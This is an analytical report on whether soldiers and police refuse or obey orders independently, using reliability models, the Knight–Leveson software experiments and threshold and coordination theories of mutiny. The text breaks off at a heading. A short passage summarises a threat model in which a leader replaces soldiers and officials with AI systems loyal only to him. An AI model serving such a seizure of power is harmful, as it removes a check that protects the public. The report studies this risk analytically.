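# Do human security forces fail independently of one another?

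## What does it mean to say that soldiers and police fail independently?

Security forces are the armies, police forces, militias and guards that use or threaten violence for a ruler or a state. For most of history, only people could carry out these forces' orders, and some of them deserted, mutinied, changed sides or declined to shoot. A few weapons now choose their own targets. The Harpy munition, for example, circles over a wide area and dives into the first enemy radar it finds. Critics of automated armies and police often argue that people fail one at a time, while machines running the same program fail together. The part of this argument about people needs checking against what soldiers and police have done.

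Scharre (2016) makes the argument most clearly in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He compares weapons that select and attack targets on their own with weapons that need a person to approve each target. In one example, a hypothetical drone hunts radars. If its software misidentifies friendly radars as hostile, the drone may keep attacking them until it runs out of missiles. Other drones of the same type have the same software and probably the same flaw, so a military has to consider the damage that all of them could do at once. By contrast, Scharre writes, "humans tend to be idiosyncratic". Two people in the same situation may reach different conclusions, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of people across a battlefield would make precisely the same mistake in the same way.

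The argument is still in use. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, drew on Scharre's work in a 2026 paper asking Congress to require at least five seconds of human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, makes a similar point outside the context of weapons. It describes Claude's decisions as more like policies than individual choices, because so many people send Claude similar requests.

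Scharre's sentence about people concerns only mistakes in targeting. By "failure" he means that a weapon no longer behaves as its operator intends, and he limits his discussion to safety and reliability. He grants that people also commit deliberate atrocities, but he does not ask whether they commit them together. Nor does he cite any study in that passage of how often soldiers make the same error.

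A targeting mistake is also a poor guide to disloyalty. A gunner who takes a friendly vehicle for a hostile one does so in seconds, from what he can see, and nobody has a reason to copy him. A soldier wondering whether to obey may have hours or days to think. He hears what the rest of his company is saying, and he knows that he will probably face punishment if he refuses alone. So even if gunners' errors were wholly independent, it would not follow that refusals are. (And gunners' errors are not always independent. Crews working from the same wrong map will shell the same wrong building.)

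### Why a ruler's need for cooperation matters

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a separate argument that deals directly with loyalty. They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers for force, civil servants for administration, and a broad workforce for everything else. They consider people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history, and they worry that a leader could replace those people with AI systems loyal to him alone.

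When a plotter needs many people and cannot be sure of any of them, this check is much stronger if they decide separately. Suppose a general needs all five battalions in the capital, and each has an 80% chance of cooperating. If they decide separately, the chance that all five cooperate is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the plan will probably fail. If they always decide alike, the chance is 80%. The check can still work without separate decisions, since a coup fails if every soldier in the country refuses to support it, however alike the soldiers are.

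The general may not need all five, though. Forethought acknowledges that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, where those battalions could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Davidson and his co-authors also don't assume that soldiers decide separately. They say that soldiers in mature democracies stay loyal partly because they expect other soldiers to, and that coups often succeed by seeming certain to succeed. In both cases, what one soldier does depends on what he thinks the others will do. This dependence helps keep an army loyal to an elected government, but it could also lead the army to support a usurper.

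### Failing to obey and failing to refuse

So far, this report has used "failure" in two or three different senses. It makes little sense to call a force reliable without saying for whom. Suppose a ruler orders a battalion to fire on an unarmed crowd, and the battalion refuses. The ruler would call this a failure, but the crowd would call it a success, and it may be the only reason they survived. If the battalion fires, the two judgments are reversed.

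Members of a force fail to obey when they do not carry out an order, and fail to refuse when they carry out one they should have refused, such as an order to kill civilians. Scharre's example of a radar-hunting drone fits neither case, because the drone hit an unintended target without anyone disobeying or giving a criminal order. His claim about people therefore needs separate tests for disobedience and for obedience to orders to kill before it can support an argument about loyalty.

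Disobedience has several forms, and writers do not always keep them apart. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, sorts them roughly as follows.

| Form | What the soldiers do | Can one soldier do it alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desertion | Leave the force without permission, typically to avoid danger | Yes |
| Mutiny | Openly defy their superiors as a group, usually while staying in the force | No |
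| Defection | Leave the force and join the ruler's opponents | Yes |
| Coup | Seize the leadership of the state, often keeping the army's structure and their own ranks | No |

Mutineers normally want something from their superiors, often pay. They may seize their barracks or occupy a town to get attention, but they are not trying to take over the state. Defectors need someone to defect to, which is why Dworschak ties defection to uprisings and civil conflict. His leading examples are the militaries that sided with protesters in Egypt and Tunisia in 2011. A coup needs no popular uprising, but it takes far more coordination than defection because the plotters have to strike at the centre of power. In a coup, a private can fail the ruler by obeying his immediate commander, as when he follows his general into the presidential palace.

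The right-hand column of the table matters for the question of independence. A soldier can desert for reasons that concern nobody else, but mutiny is collective, so the soldiers within a mutinous battalion have by definition not failed independently of one another. This doesn't settle whether one battalion's mutiny makes a mutiny in the next more likely. Soldiers in a company may act almost as one while the companies of an army behave quite differently from each other. The answer could easily differ for soldiers, companies and whole services, so any claim that "people" fail independently should specify which of these it covers. Battalions and police units usually matter more than individuals to a ruler facing a revolt, or to a crowd facing a ruler.

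### Independence, common cause and contagion

Two units fail independently if learning that one has failed doesn't change the probability that the other has. The chance that both fail is then the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second does. Suppose a soldier in a northern garrison deserts because his father is ill, and one in the south deserts because he owes money to his sergeant. A commander who hears about the first desertion has no reason to watch the second soldier more closely.

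In a common-cause failure, several units fail because one thing acts on all of them. The plainest military case is unpaid wages. If the treasury stops paying the whole army in March, garrisons that have never been in touch may all mutiny in April. A loss of foreign support can have the same effect. Dworschak, drawing on work by the sociologist Sharon Nepstad, cites East Germany in 1989, where the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev chose not to intervene during the uprisings and large-scale defections followed. Every part of the security forces could see from his inaction that their government's most important ally would not rescue it.

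In contagion, one unit's failure makes another's more likely, because the second sees the first fail or expects it to. Soldiers would rather not fight for the losing side. When a garrison opens its gates to the rebels, the government's prospects get worse, and the commander of the next garrison has a stronger reason to open his. Dworschak calls this bandwagoning. Expecting other units to fail may be enough. He cites Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham's finding that military leaders avoid ordering deployments that might divide their soldiers and cause units to break away. A general who keeps his troops in barracks for that reason has failed his ruler, even though no battalion has refused an order.

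Shared causes and contagion are hard to distinguish in practice. Gorbachev's inaction was a shared cause, but it presumably worked through expectations too, because an officer who heard the news also knew that his colleagues had heard it and could guess what they were thinking. The difference still matters to a ruler because the remedies differ. He can remove a shared cause such as unpaid wages by paying what he owes. He might limit contagion by cutting the telephone lines or posting the doubtful regiment far from the others.

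Some rulers go further and reorganise the whole force so that it cannot easily unite against them, a practice known as coup-proofing. One method is to split the force into rival services with separate commands, so that if one turns on the government the others can fight it. Dworschak describes this practice and notes that it can breed grievances and make soldiers more likely to join an uprising. If soldiers and units reliably failed one at a time, rulers would have much less reason to accept a weaker and angrier army in order to keep them apart.

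### Why the average is not enough

A ruler or a citizen needs to know more than how often units refuse. Suppose the ruler orders all five battalions from the earlier example to fire on a crowd, and each has a one-in-five chance of refusing. On average one battalion refuses, whether the five decide separately or always decide alike. But if they always decide alike, either all five refuse or none does.

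Suppose five battalions are ordered to fire and each has a 20% chance of refusing, so that on average one refuses. If they decide separately, there is a 33% chance that none refuses, a 41% chance that exactly one does, and about a 1 in 3,000 chance that all five do. If they always make the same decision, there is an 80% chance that all five fire, a 20% chance that all five refuse, and no chance that only one refuses.

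Keeping one spare battalion in reserve is a reasonable precaution if battalions decide separately, since the ruler will usually lose one or none, and when he loses more it will most often be two. The reserve is useless if all the battalions share a single decision, because it will refuse whenever the others do. A ruler who knows only the average number of refusals might think himself safe with one spare in either case.

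Separate decisions can endanger a crowd. One battalion with live ammunition is enough for a massacre, and if the five decide separately, the ruler will almost certainly find one willing to shoot. The crowd is safe only if all five refuse, which happens one time in five if they decide alike and practically never if they decide separately. This is the reverse of the coup that needed all five, where separate decisions protected the public. Whether it is good for soldiers to fail independently therefore depends on how many of them the ruler needs. Judging this requires the failure distribution, which is the probability of each possible number of units failing at once.

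### What would count as evidence

The best test would be to compare similar units that received the same order at about the same time. If they decided independently, the number refusing should stay fairly close to the average from one occasion to the next, and knowing what one battalion did should not help predict what its neighbour will do. Long stretches of obedience broken by days when nearly everyone refuses would count against independence. So would refusals that start in unconnected places soon after one event, which would suggest a common cause, or that spread along roads and railways from one garrison to the next, which would suggest contagion.

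History rarely offers such a clean test. Units differ in how likely they are to refuse orders. If conscripts refuse often and palace guards hardly ever do, two conscript battalions may refuse on the same day without either having influenced the other. Soldiers in a single revolution also live through the same defeats and shortages, so for judging the effect of shared causes, an army of 200,000 is closer to one observation than to 200,000. The historical record also overrepresents large collapses. Historians write books about armies that dissolved in a week, while a day on which two companies out of forty refused to march may survive only in a court-martial file, if at all. Counting famous collapses will therefore make soldiers seem to act together more often than they do.

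The argument against automated forces also does not require full independence. It can hold even if mutinies spread, as long as people fail together less often, or less completely, than machines running the same program. A pattern of human forces collapsing as suddenly and completely as machines do in a software fault would seriously weaken the argument, though a single dramatic collapse would not refute it.

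Obedience to criminal orders needs its own evidence, because soldiers who disagree about pay could still act alike when ordered to kill. The useful cases are those in which several ordinary units received the same order to shoot civilians and someone recorded what each unit did. If some units shot and others refused, that would be some evidence that people decide separately. If nearly all of them shot, differences between the soldiers did very little to protect the victims.

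## How can failing together be measured?

Nuclear power plants have spare equipment so that if one pump fails to start when the reactor needs cooling water, another should work. Suppose a plant has three pumps and each fails on one demand in a hundred. If they fail independently, all three fail on one demand in a million. But the pumps probably came from the same factory, and the same crew maintains them. A crew that fits the wrong seal to one pump may well fit it to all three. Reliability engineers have modeled such common-cause failures since the 1970s, and much of their arithmetic also applies to battalions.

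### Models built for pumps and valves

The simplest of these is the beta-factor model. Let Q be the probability that a part fails, whatever the reason. The engineer assumes that a share β of this probability comes from causes that hit every part in the group at once, and that the rest comes from causes peculiar to the part. All n parts fail together if a shared cause strikes, or if every part happens to fail for reasons of its own:

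P(all n fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

If ten parts each have a 5% chance of failing, and a tenth of that chance is shared (Q = 0.05, β = 0.1, n = 10), the shared term is 0.005. The other term is negligible at 0.045¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. All ten parts therefore fail together about once in 200 trials, compared with about once in ten trillion (10⁻¹³) if they were fully independent. An engineer who overlooked the shared tenth would underestimate the chance of total failure by a factor of about 50 billion. Adding an eleventh part would barely reduce that chance.

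People still calculate as if the shared part were zero. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Lyzr calculate that if five AI agents each err 5% of the time and then vote, the majority will be wrong only 0.11% of the time. This assumes that the errors are independent, though they also discuss relaxing that assumption. If a tenth of each agent's errors came from a cause common to all five, those shared errors alone would make the majority wrong 0.5% of the time.

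The beta-factor model is crude, though. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a manual for reliability software, explains that the model includes only failures of single parts and failures of the whole group. If three battalions out of ten mutinied, the model would have to treat the mutinies as independent failures that happened to coincide.

The Marshall-Olkin model (1967) allows for partial failures. It has a separate shock for every combination of parts. With three pumps there are seven: one for each pump alone, one for each pair and one for all three. With ten parts there are 1,023, which is too many to estimate, so engineers usually treat similar parts as interchangeable and consider only how many fail. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues set out this simplification for the US nuclear regulator in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (2021).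 For three pumps, the chance that a given pump fails becomes Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃, where Q₁ is the chance of a shock to that pump alone, Q₂ the chance of a shock to one particular pair, and Q₃ the chance of a shock to all three. Q₂ is doubled because each pump belongs to two pairs.

The alpha-factor model, which the regulator uses, is based on records of past failures. The factor αₖ is the share of all failure events in which exactly k parts failed. Suppose plants with three pumps have logged 100 failure events, of which 95 disabled one pump, three disabled two and two disabled all three. The alpha factors are then 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. These events add up to 107 pump failures, six of which occurred when all three pumps failed. If an engineer finds that one pump has failed, the chance that the other two have also failed is therefore about 6%. A historian with good enough archives could calculate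 the same factors for garrisons, counting mutinies as failures.

### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Software engineers once hoped that people who worked apart would fail independently. They proposed having separate teams each write a version of the same program, then running all the versions and taking a majority vote of their outputs. This method, called N-version programming, gives its full benefit only if the versions fail independently.

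Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program from the same specification. Each version had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs and checked its answers against a reference program.

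Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened about 126 times. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

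About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. Others had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but handled only one of the two cases. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so the distance between them did not prevent students from making the same mistakes.

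Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of these faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had never tested independence in their own experiments. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which rejected independence too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI and again found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

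Voting still helped a great deal. According to the *Reply*, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a majority of three programs failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, a majority of three would have failed on about one. So the students' mistakes were far from independent, but also far from identical.

This result is relevant to Scharre's remark that people tend to be idiosyncratic, because it shows that keeping people apart isn't enough to make their errors independent. Several people working separately may all get the same tricky part of a problem wrong. But the experiment covered one small program, and the students were solving a geometry problem at leisure, which is not much like picking out a target under fire. It also didn't test loyalty.

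### A failure rate that every unit shares

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee had already explained how this could happen. They imagined a large population of programmers and asked what proportion of them would get each input wrong. If some inputs are hard for everyone and others are easy, even programs written separately will tend to fail on the same inputs. Failures are independent only if the proportion is the same for practically every input.

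They illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 60% chance. The two conditions are equally likely, and both coins are always under the same one. Over many tosses each coin lands tails half the time, so if they were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. They do so 26% of the time (half of 0.4² plus half of 0.6²) because they share the condition, even though neither coin affects the other.

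For soldiers, the equivalent of a hard input is a bad day. Let P be the chance that a battalion refuses an order on a particular occasion. It might be low when the army is winning and has been paid, and high after a defeat. Call its long-run average p. Suppose that once the day's rate is fixed, the battalions decide separately. Two of them both refuse with probability P², which averages out at p² + Var(P), where Var(P) is the variance of P, a measure of how much it moves around. Independence would give p² alone, so Var(P) is the whole of the excess. Dividing it by p(1 − p), the variance of one battalion's yes-or-no decision, gives the correlation:

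ρ = Var(P) / (p(1 − p))

If P never changes, ρ is 0. If P is always either 0 or 1, so that on any given day everybody refuses or nobody does, ρ is 1. The number refusing out of n battalions then has the variance

np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A small correlation can matter so much in a large force because of the factor on the right. For the coins, ρ is only 0.04, which most people watching two coins would ignore. But with a hundred such coins, the factor is nearly 5, and the standard deviation of the number of tails rises from 5 to about 11.

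The same factor also gives a rough idea of how many separate decisions a force contains. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) uses it to discount reports that draw on a common source. Under certain assumptions, m reports with correlation ρ count as only m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Similarly, if the decisions of m battalions have correlation ρ, the share refusing varies as much as it would among that many independent battalions. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large the army, so at a correlation of 0.04 even a thousand battalions are equivalent to fewer than 25 independent ones.

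### A hundred battalions

Suppose a ruler has a hundred battalions, and each refuses an order 5% of the time. He can manage without a few, but loses control if twenty or more refuse at once.

If the battalions decide independently, he has almost nothing to fear. About five, give or take two, refuse a given order, and twenty or more refuse about once in ten million orders.

Now suppose that on 4% of occasions something like a lost battle or a missed payday affects the whole army, and every battalion's chance of refusing rises to 80%. On all other occasions the chance is 1.875%. The average is still 5%, because 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.01875 = 0.05. The variance of P is about 0.0234, which makes ρ about 0.49.

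| | Independent battalions | Battalions with a shared shock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number refusing | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 15.4 |
| Chance that nobody refuses | 0.6% | 14% |
| Chance that a second battalion refuses, given that one has | 5% | 52% |
| Chance that twenty or more refuse | About 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 25 |

For a ruler who fears losing twenty battalions, the risk is nearly 400,000 times higher, though the average battalion is as loyal as before. By the measure Bara uses, his hundred battalions are equivalent to about two independent ones.

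The ruler can't fix this by recruiting more battalions. A bigger army makes it less likely that an unusually large share will refuse, but only if the battalions are independent. With the shared shock, he loses most of his force on 4% of occasions whether he has a hundred battalions or a thousand. Eckhardt and Lee found the same limit in software. On an input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong, adding more programs to the vote makes a wrong majority more likely.

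Making the battalions less alike might do more good. Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* and showed that simultaneous failures become less likely if programming teams use different methods, presumably because they then find different inputs hard. A ruler does something similar by recruiting one service from the villages and another from the capital. A bad harvest may turn the village recruits against him but not the others.

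Even a correct value of ρ doesn't determine how bad the worst days are. Suppose instead that on 49% of occasions all hundred battalions follow one common decision, which has a 5% chance of being a refusal, and that otherwise each battalion decides separately with the same chance of refusing. The average is still five refusals and ρ is still about 0.49. But now all hundred refuse together about once in 40 orders, whereas in the example with the shock around 80 refuse on a bad day and all hundred practically never do. This difference matters because a ruler might survive with twenty loyal battalions but will not survive with none. For a related reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together. The full failure distribution contains more information, when it is available.

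### One correlation for refusing and obeying

The example has so far counted failures to obey, but the correlation is the same for failures to refuse. Every battalion either refuses or obeys, so the number obeying is always a hundred minus the number refusing. Counting obedience instead of refusals therefore changes neither Var(P) nor p(1 − p).

The ruler and the crowd need to look at opposite ends of the distribution. The ruler worries that very many battalions will refuse an order. A crowd that hopes at least one battalion will refuse, and perhaps stand in the way of the others, worries that none will. In the example, the shared shock makes both outcomes more common. Twenty or more battalions refuse once in 25 orders. All hundred obey once in seven orders, compared with about once in 170 if they decide independently.

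This holds for one kind of order at a time. Both p and ρ may differ for an order to shoot prisoners, so a correlation estimated from mutinies over pay can't simply be applied to massacres.

### What the models leave out

None of these models includes contagion, because pumps do not respond to seeing other pumps fail. In the shared-rate model, a bad day affects all the battalions, but they do not influence one another. If a mutiny spreads from one garrison to the next, an analyst fitting the model will still get a high ρ and will probably attribute it to a shared shock that never happened. The analyst will also miss the order of events, which may be the best evidence of how the mutiny developed. Threshold models, in which each person refuses once enough others have, are better suited to contagion.

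Armies also have a hierarchy. Suppose the hundred battalions belong to ten divisions of ten, every battalion does what its general does, and each general refuses 5% of the time, independently of the other generals. Most pairs of battalions belong to different divisions and are uncorrelated, so the average correlation across all pairs is only 0.09. Yet twenty or more battalions refuse about once in 12 orders, because this takes only two generals. That is twice as often as in the shared-shock example, even though the correlation there is more than five times as high. All ten generals practically never refuse together, so this army is much more likely to split than to dissolve. An analyst who treats the battalions as interchangeable would miss the effect of their shared commanders.

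Real units also differ in how often they refuse. If conscripts refuse more often than palace guards and each battalion otherwise decides for itself, the total number of refusals varies, if anything, slightly less than the formula suggests. But if a ruler sends conscripts to one protest and guards to the next, refusals cluster on the conscripts' days, and the army seems to suffer from shared shocks when only the choice of unit has changed. Knight and Leveson avoided this problem by running every program on the same inputs and using each program's own failure rate in their calculation, which nobody can do with battalions.

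Causes also differ in how many soldiers they affect. Unpaid wages affect every unit on the same payroll, while a religious appeal may move only soldiers of one faith. Ma and colleagues note that the ordinary alpha-factor model does not represent causes explicitly, and they prefer a version with separate factors for each way a failure could reach several parts. An analyst of armies would want the same, but would first have to decide which units could share which cause. Even nuclear engineers find this kind of grouping hard. The US regulator, the NRC, acknowledged in 2025 that uncertainties in its models could sometimes lead to overstating the potential for common-cause failure, and named the grouping of parts as an area that might need better guidance.

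The worst difficulty is the lack of data. Knight and Leveson had a million trials, while a battalion may receive an order to fire on a crowd once in its existence, or never. In the example with the shared shock, a ruler who had given 17 orders would still have an even chance of never having met a bad day. If he had met none, he would put his battalions' refusal rate at about 2% and think they were deciding separately. No one could watch an army long enough to confirm that twenty battalions refuse together only once in ten million orders. Butler and Finelli likewise argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for programs that must almost never fail, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

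Nuclear engineers partly make up for the shortage of data by pooling records from many plants. Kelly and Hemphill used simulations of such sparse, mixed data to compare methods for estimating common-cause failures. Methods that assume a shock gives every part the same chance of failing, much like the shock in the battalion example, worked best for extremely rare joint failures. But they could also understate the risk when the real failures did not fit that pattern. Pooling records from different armies is riskier still, because garrisons a century apart have much less in common than pumps from the same factory.

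## How does one refusal lead to others?

Soldiers facing a crowd can see whether the company next to them is firing, and that may decide whether they fire too. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) built a simple model of how such choices combine. He wrote mostly about riots, but he meant the model to apply to any choice between two actions whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others choose each. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before he will. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts even if no one else has. In a group of a hundred, someone with a threshold of 80 waits until 80 others have acted.

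Suppose a ruler orders a hundred companies to fire on a crowd, and each company acts as a single decision-maker. Each has a threshold, which is the number of other companies that must refuse before it does. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one company at each. The company with threshold 0 refuses first. The company with threshold 1 sees this and refuses too. Those two refusals are enough for the company with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all hundred have refused.

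If the company whose threshold is 1 is replaced with one whose threshold is 2, the same company refuses first, but no other company will follow a single example, so the other 99 fire. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. A newspaper would probably report a disloyal army in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, though the two armies are almost identical. Granovetter concludes that inferring what individuals want from what the group did is risky.

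The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of companies that have refused by round t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. The companies that have refused by the next round are those whose thresholds r(t) has already met:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The chain stops at the first value of r for which F(r) = r.

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a normal distribution, or bell curve. He kept the average threshold at 25 in a group of 100 and varied only the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rises towards about 12.2, the number who act grows slowly to about six. Just past that point, it jumps to nearly 100. Solving the equation confirms the jump, with about four companies refusing at a standard deviation of 12 and practically all of them at 12.5.

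In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020), Macy and Evtushenko simulated random groups of a hundred people at this critical spread. A quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. The share who acted averaged 25%, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. Put into the earlier formula for correlated battalions, those figures give a correlation of about 0.94. Yet the simulation contains no lost battle or missed payday, and each person's threshold is a separate random draw. People can therefore be as idiosyncratic as Scharre says and still fail together, if they watch each other. (The correlation is this high only near the critical spread. Well below it nearly every cascade fails, and well above it nearly every one succeeds.)

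### When differences between soldiers help refusal spread

If every company waits for about 25 others to refuse, none will. If companies vary, a few will refuse first and some will follow after only a handful of refusals. A ruler whose soldiers are all equally cautious may therefore be safer than one whose soldiers are just as cautious on average but include some who refuse readily. Littlewood and Miller found the opposite for software, where differences between programs made joint failures rarer, but in their case one program's failure could not trigger another's.

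Variety in thresholds can also stop a cascade, because it adds companies that will never refuse as well as companies that will start. With the average threshold still at 25, a standard deviation of 50 leads to about 90 refusals and one of 100 to about 66. If thresholds are normally distributed with an average of 50 or higher, no more than half the force will refuse, however much the thresholds vary. A gap in the thresholds can also stop a mutiny. Ten conscript companies with thresholds from 0 to 9 will all refuse, but if the other ninety are guards with a threshold of 30, none of the guards will join them.

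So far each company has followed its threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko also let people act out of character about 3% of the time and reverse their decisions. At the critical spread, almost every cascade reached the whole group within about 25 rounds, because someone acting on impulse can fill a gap in the thresholds. The effect was stronger in groups of a thousand and much weaker in groups of ten. So a little individual unpredictability can make a large force more likely to fail as a whole. But people in the simulation reconsider many times, while companies facing a crowd may get only two or three rounds before someone fires.

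Who can see whom also matters. In one version of his model, Granovetter counted friends twice. A man with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 people out of 100 acting will hold back. If he has 20 friends there and 15 have acted, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. Yet when Granovetter's colleague simulated groups with thresholds from 0 to 99 and ties of this kind, the most common result was one person acting instead of a hundred. The chain from the first person to the hundredth depends on everyone responding to the total, and people who respond mainly to their friends often break it. A ruler may benefit from posting his regiments far apart because the distance could break the chain in the same way.

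### Disloyalty that nobody can see

Rulers would have less to fear from cascades if they could see the thresholds, but the economist Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains why they usually can't. He distinguishes the private preference a person would express in a secret ballot from the preference that person shows in public. Siding with the stronger party brings rewards and safety, but hiding an opinion means giving up some integrity. A person will therefore turn against the government openly only if he dislikes it enough and expects enough others to do the same.

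In one of Kuran's numerical examples, a fifth of the population (weighted by influence) privately wants a complete change, but everyone publicly supports the government. If people came to believe that more than 15% had joined the opposition, the opposition would grow until it included everyone, but if they believed that only 10% had, it would shrink to nothing. Until something shifts their beliefs, the country looks just like one in which a revolution is impossible.

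Soldiers have especially good reasons to pretend to be loyal, since a disloyal remark can end in a court martial. A general inspecting a battalion can't tell whether it would refuse orders after seeing one refusal or only after seeing fifty. The soldiers don't know how many of the others would refuse either. A man who would refuse if ten others did may be standing among twenty who feel the same, but he will still obey if none of them has spoken.

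Kuran applies this to Petrograd, then the Russian capital, in February 1917. The regiments that normally protected the Tsar were at the front, and their replacements were new recruits with less training and more sympathy for the townspeople. The garrison collapsed when it faced the crowds, although both the Tsar's supporters and his enemies had thought the army reliable.

The observers' surprise proves that they misjudged the garrison. It is weaker evidence that the soldiers had been hiding disloyalty, because some may have changed their minds in the street. Asking the soldiers afterwards would not settle this because, as Kuran points out, people exaggerate their part in a successful revolution and claim to have lost faith in the old order earlier than they did.

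### Obeying because others will obey

Dragu and Lupu's *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* (2018) deals with the agents who carry out a ruler's orders. When dissent is weak, the ruler can probably crush it regardless of what any one unit does, and a soldier who refuses can expect punishment. Once dissent is strong enough, the ruler's survival depends on how many agents obey. Repression then becomes a coordination game, in which each agent does best by doing what he expects the others to do.

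*Following orders*, Lupu's short OpenGlobalRights article for human rights advocates, describes the choice facing a soldier ordered to fire on protesters. If he refuses while the rest of his unit shoots, the ruler will probably stay in power and the soldier may face a firing squad. If he shoots while the others refuse, the ruler may fall, and the next government may put him on trial, or protesters may attack him before it can.

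Suppose, using invented numbers, that the soldier loses 10 by refusing if the regime survives and nothing if it falls, while by obeying he loses 6 if it falls and nothing if it survives. Let q be his estimate of the chance that it survives. His expected loss is 10q if he refuses and 6(1 − q) if he obeys, so he refuses if q is below 6/16, or 37.5%. If guilt over shooting unarmed people adds 4 to his loss from obeying, whatever happens to the regime, he refuses if q is below 62.5%. He will still shoot if he is confident that the others will. He would refuse regardless only if his guilt added more than 10.

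If all the soldiers reason this way, the game has more than one equilibrium (an outcome in which no soldier gains by changing only his own choice). If they all expect the others to obey, they all fire, the regime survives, and firing was the prudent choice for each of them. If they all expect the others to refuse, nobody fires, the regime falls, and refusing was the prudent choice. The soldiers have the same grievances and face the same punishments in both cases.

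The choice between them may depend on a focal point, an outcome that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Lupu's article takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked his students where in New York they would go to meet someone if they hadn't agreed on a place. The most common answer was Grand Central Terminal. Refusing to shoot civilians could become a focal point too, and then the ruler might never give the order. Dragu and Lupu find that expectations have the most potential to restrain repression in regimes between democracy and full autocracy.

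Expectations can sustain obedience just as strongly. Suppose each of a hundred companies has a threshold of 1, meaning that it would refuse if it saw one other refuse. None refuses first, so all hundred fire. Their failures to refuse would be almost perfectly correlated, even though hardly any of the soldiers wanted to shoot. Granovetter cites a similar case from the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most of the boys didn't think stealing was right or particularly want to do it, but none could say so without losing status, so they stole together. Firing may also make the next order easier to give, because a company that has killed protesters has more to fear from a change of government.

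### Private signals and global games

A theory in which everyone might obey or everyone might refuse is of limited use if it doesn't predict which will happen. Global games, which the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993, can often reduce the possible outcomes to one. In these games, each player has a private, slightly inaccurate signal of the regime's strength, so no player can be sure what the others believe.

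In *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability* (2018), Tyson and Smith use this method to study a regime under threat. Its opponents choose whether to rebel, and its adherents choose whether to support or desert it. The regime survives if its underlying strength and its adherents' support together outweigh the rebels. Some regimes in the model are weak enough to fall, or strong enough to survive, whatever anyone does.

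These extremes help us work out the cases in between. A soldier with a very bad signal deserts whatever he expects his comrades to do. A soldier with a slightly better signal realises that some of his comrades probably have very bad ones, expects them to desert, and deserts too. The same reasoning applies in reverse, starting from the strongest regimes, where soldiers stay whatever happens. If the two lines of reasoning meet, there is a single cut-off signal below which soldiers desert and above which they stay.

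The cut-off for the invented soldiers is easy to calculate if they have only private signals. Let θ be the share of refusals that the regime can withstand. A soldier whose signal is exactly at the cut-off doesn't know what share of the others have worse signals than his. Every share of refusals from 0 to 100% seems equally likely to him, so he puts the regime's chance of survival at θ. He is undecided about refusing when θ is 37.5%, or 62.5% if shooting troubles his conscience. A regime that could withstand 40% refusing would therefore survive if its soldiers felt no guilt, but fall if they did.

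When private signals are accurate, nearly all the soldiers will be on the same side of the cut-off. If the regime then weakens slightly, nearly all of them can switch from obeying to refusing, even though none has seen another refuse.

However, the method does not always leave a single outcome. If public news is much more precise than private signals, all the soldiers rely on the same information and both outcomes become possible again. Tyson and Smith find that this can also happen when the adherents make up a large enough part of the regime's strength, as may well be the case for a ruler who depends on his army.

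### What changes soldiers' expectations

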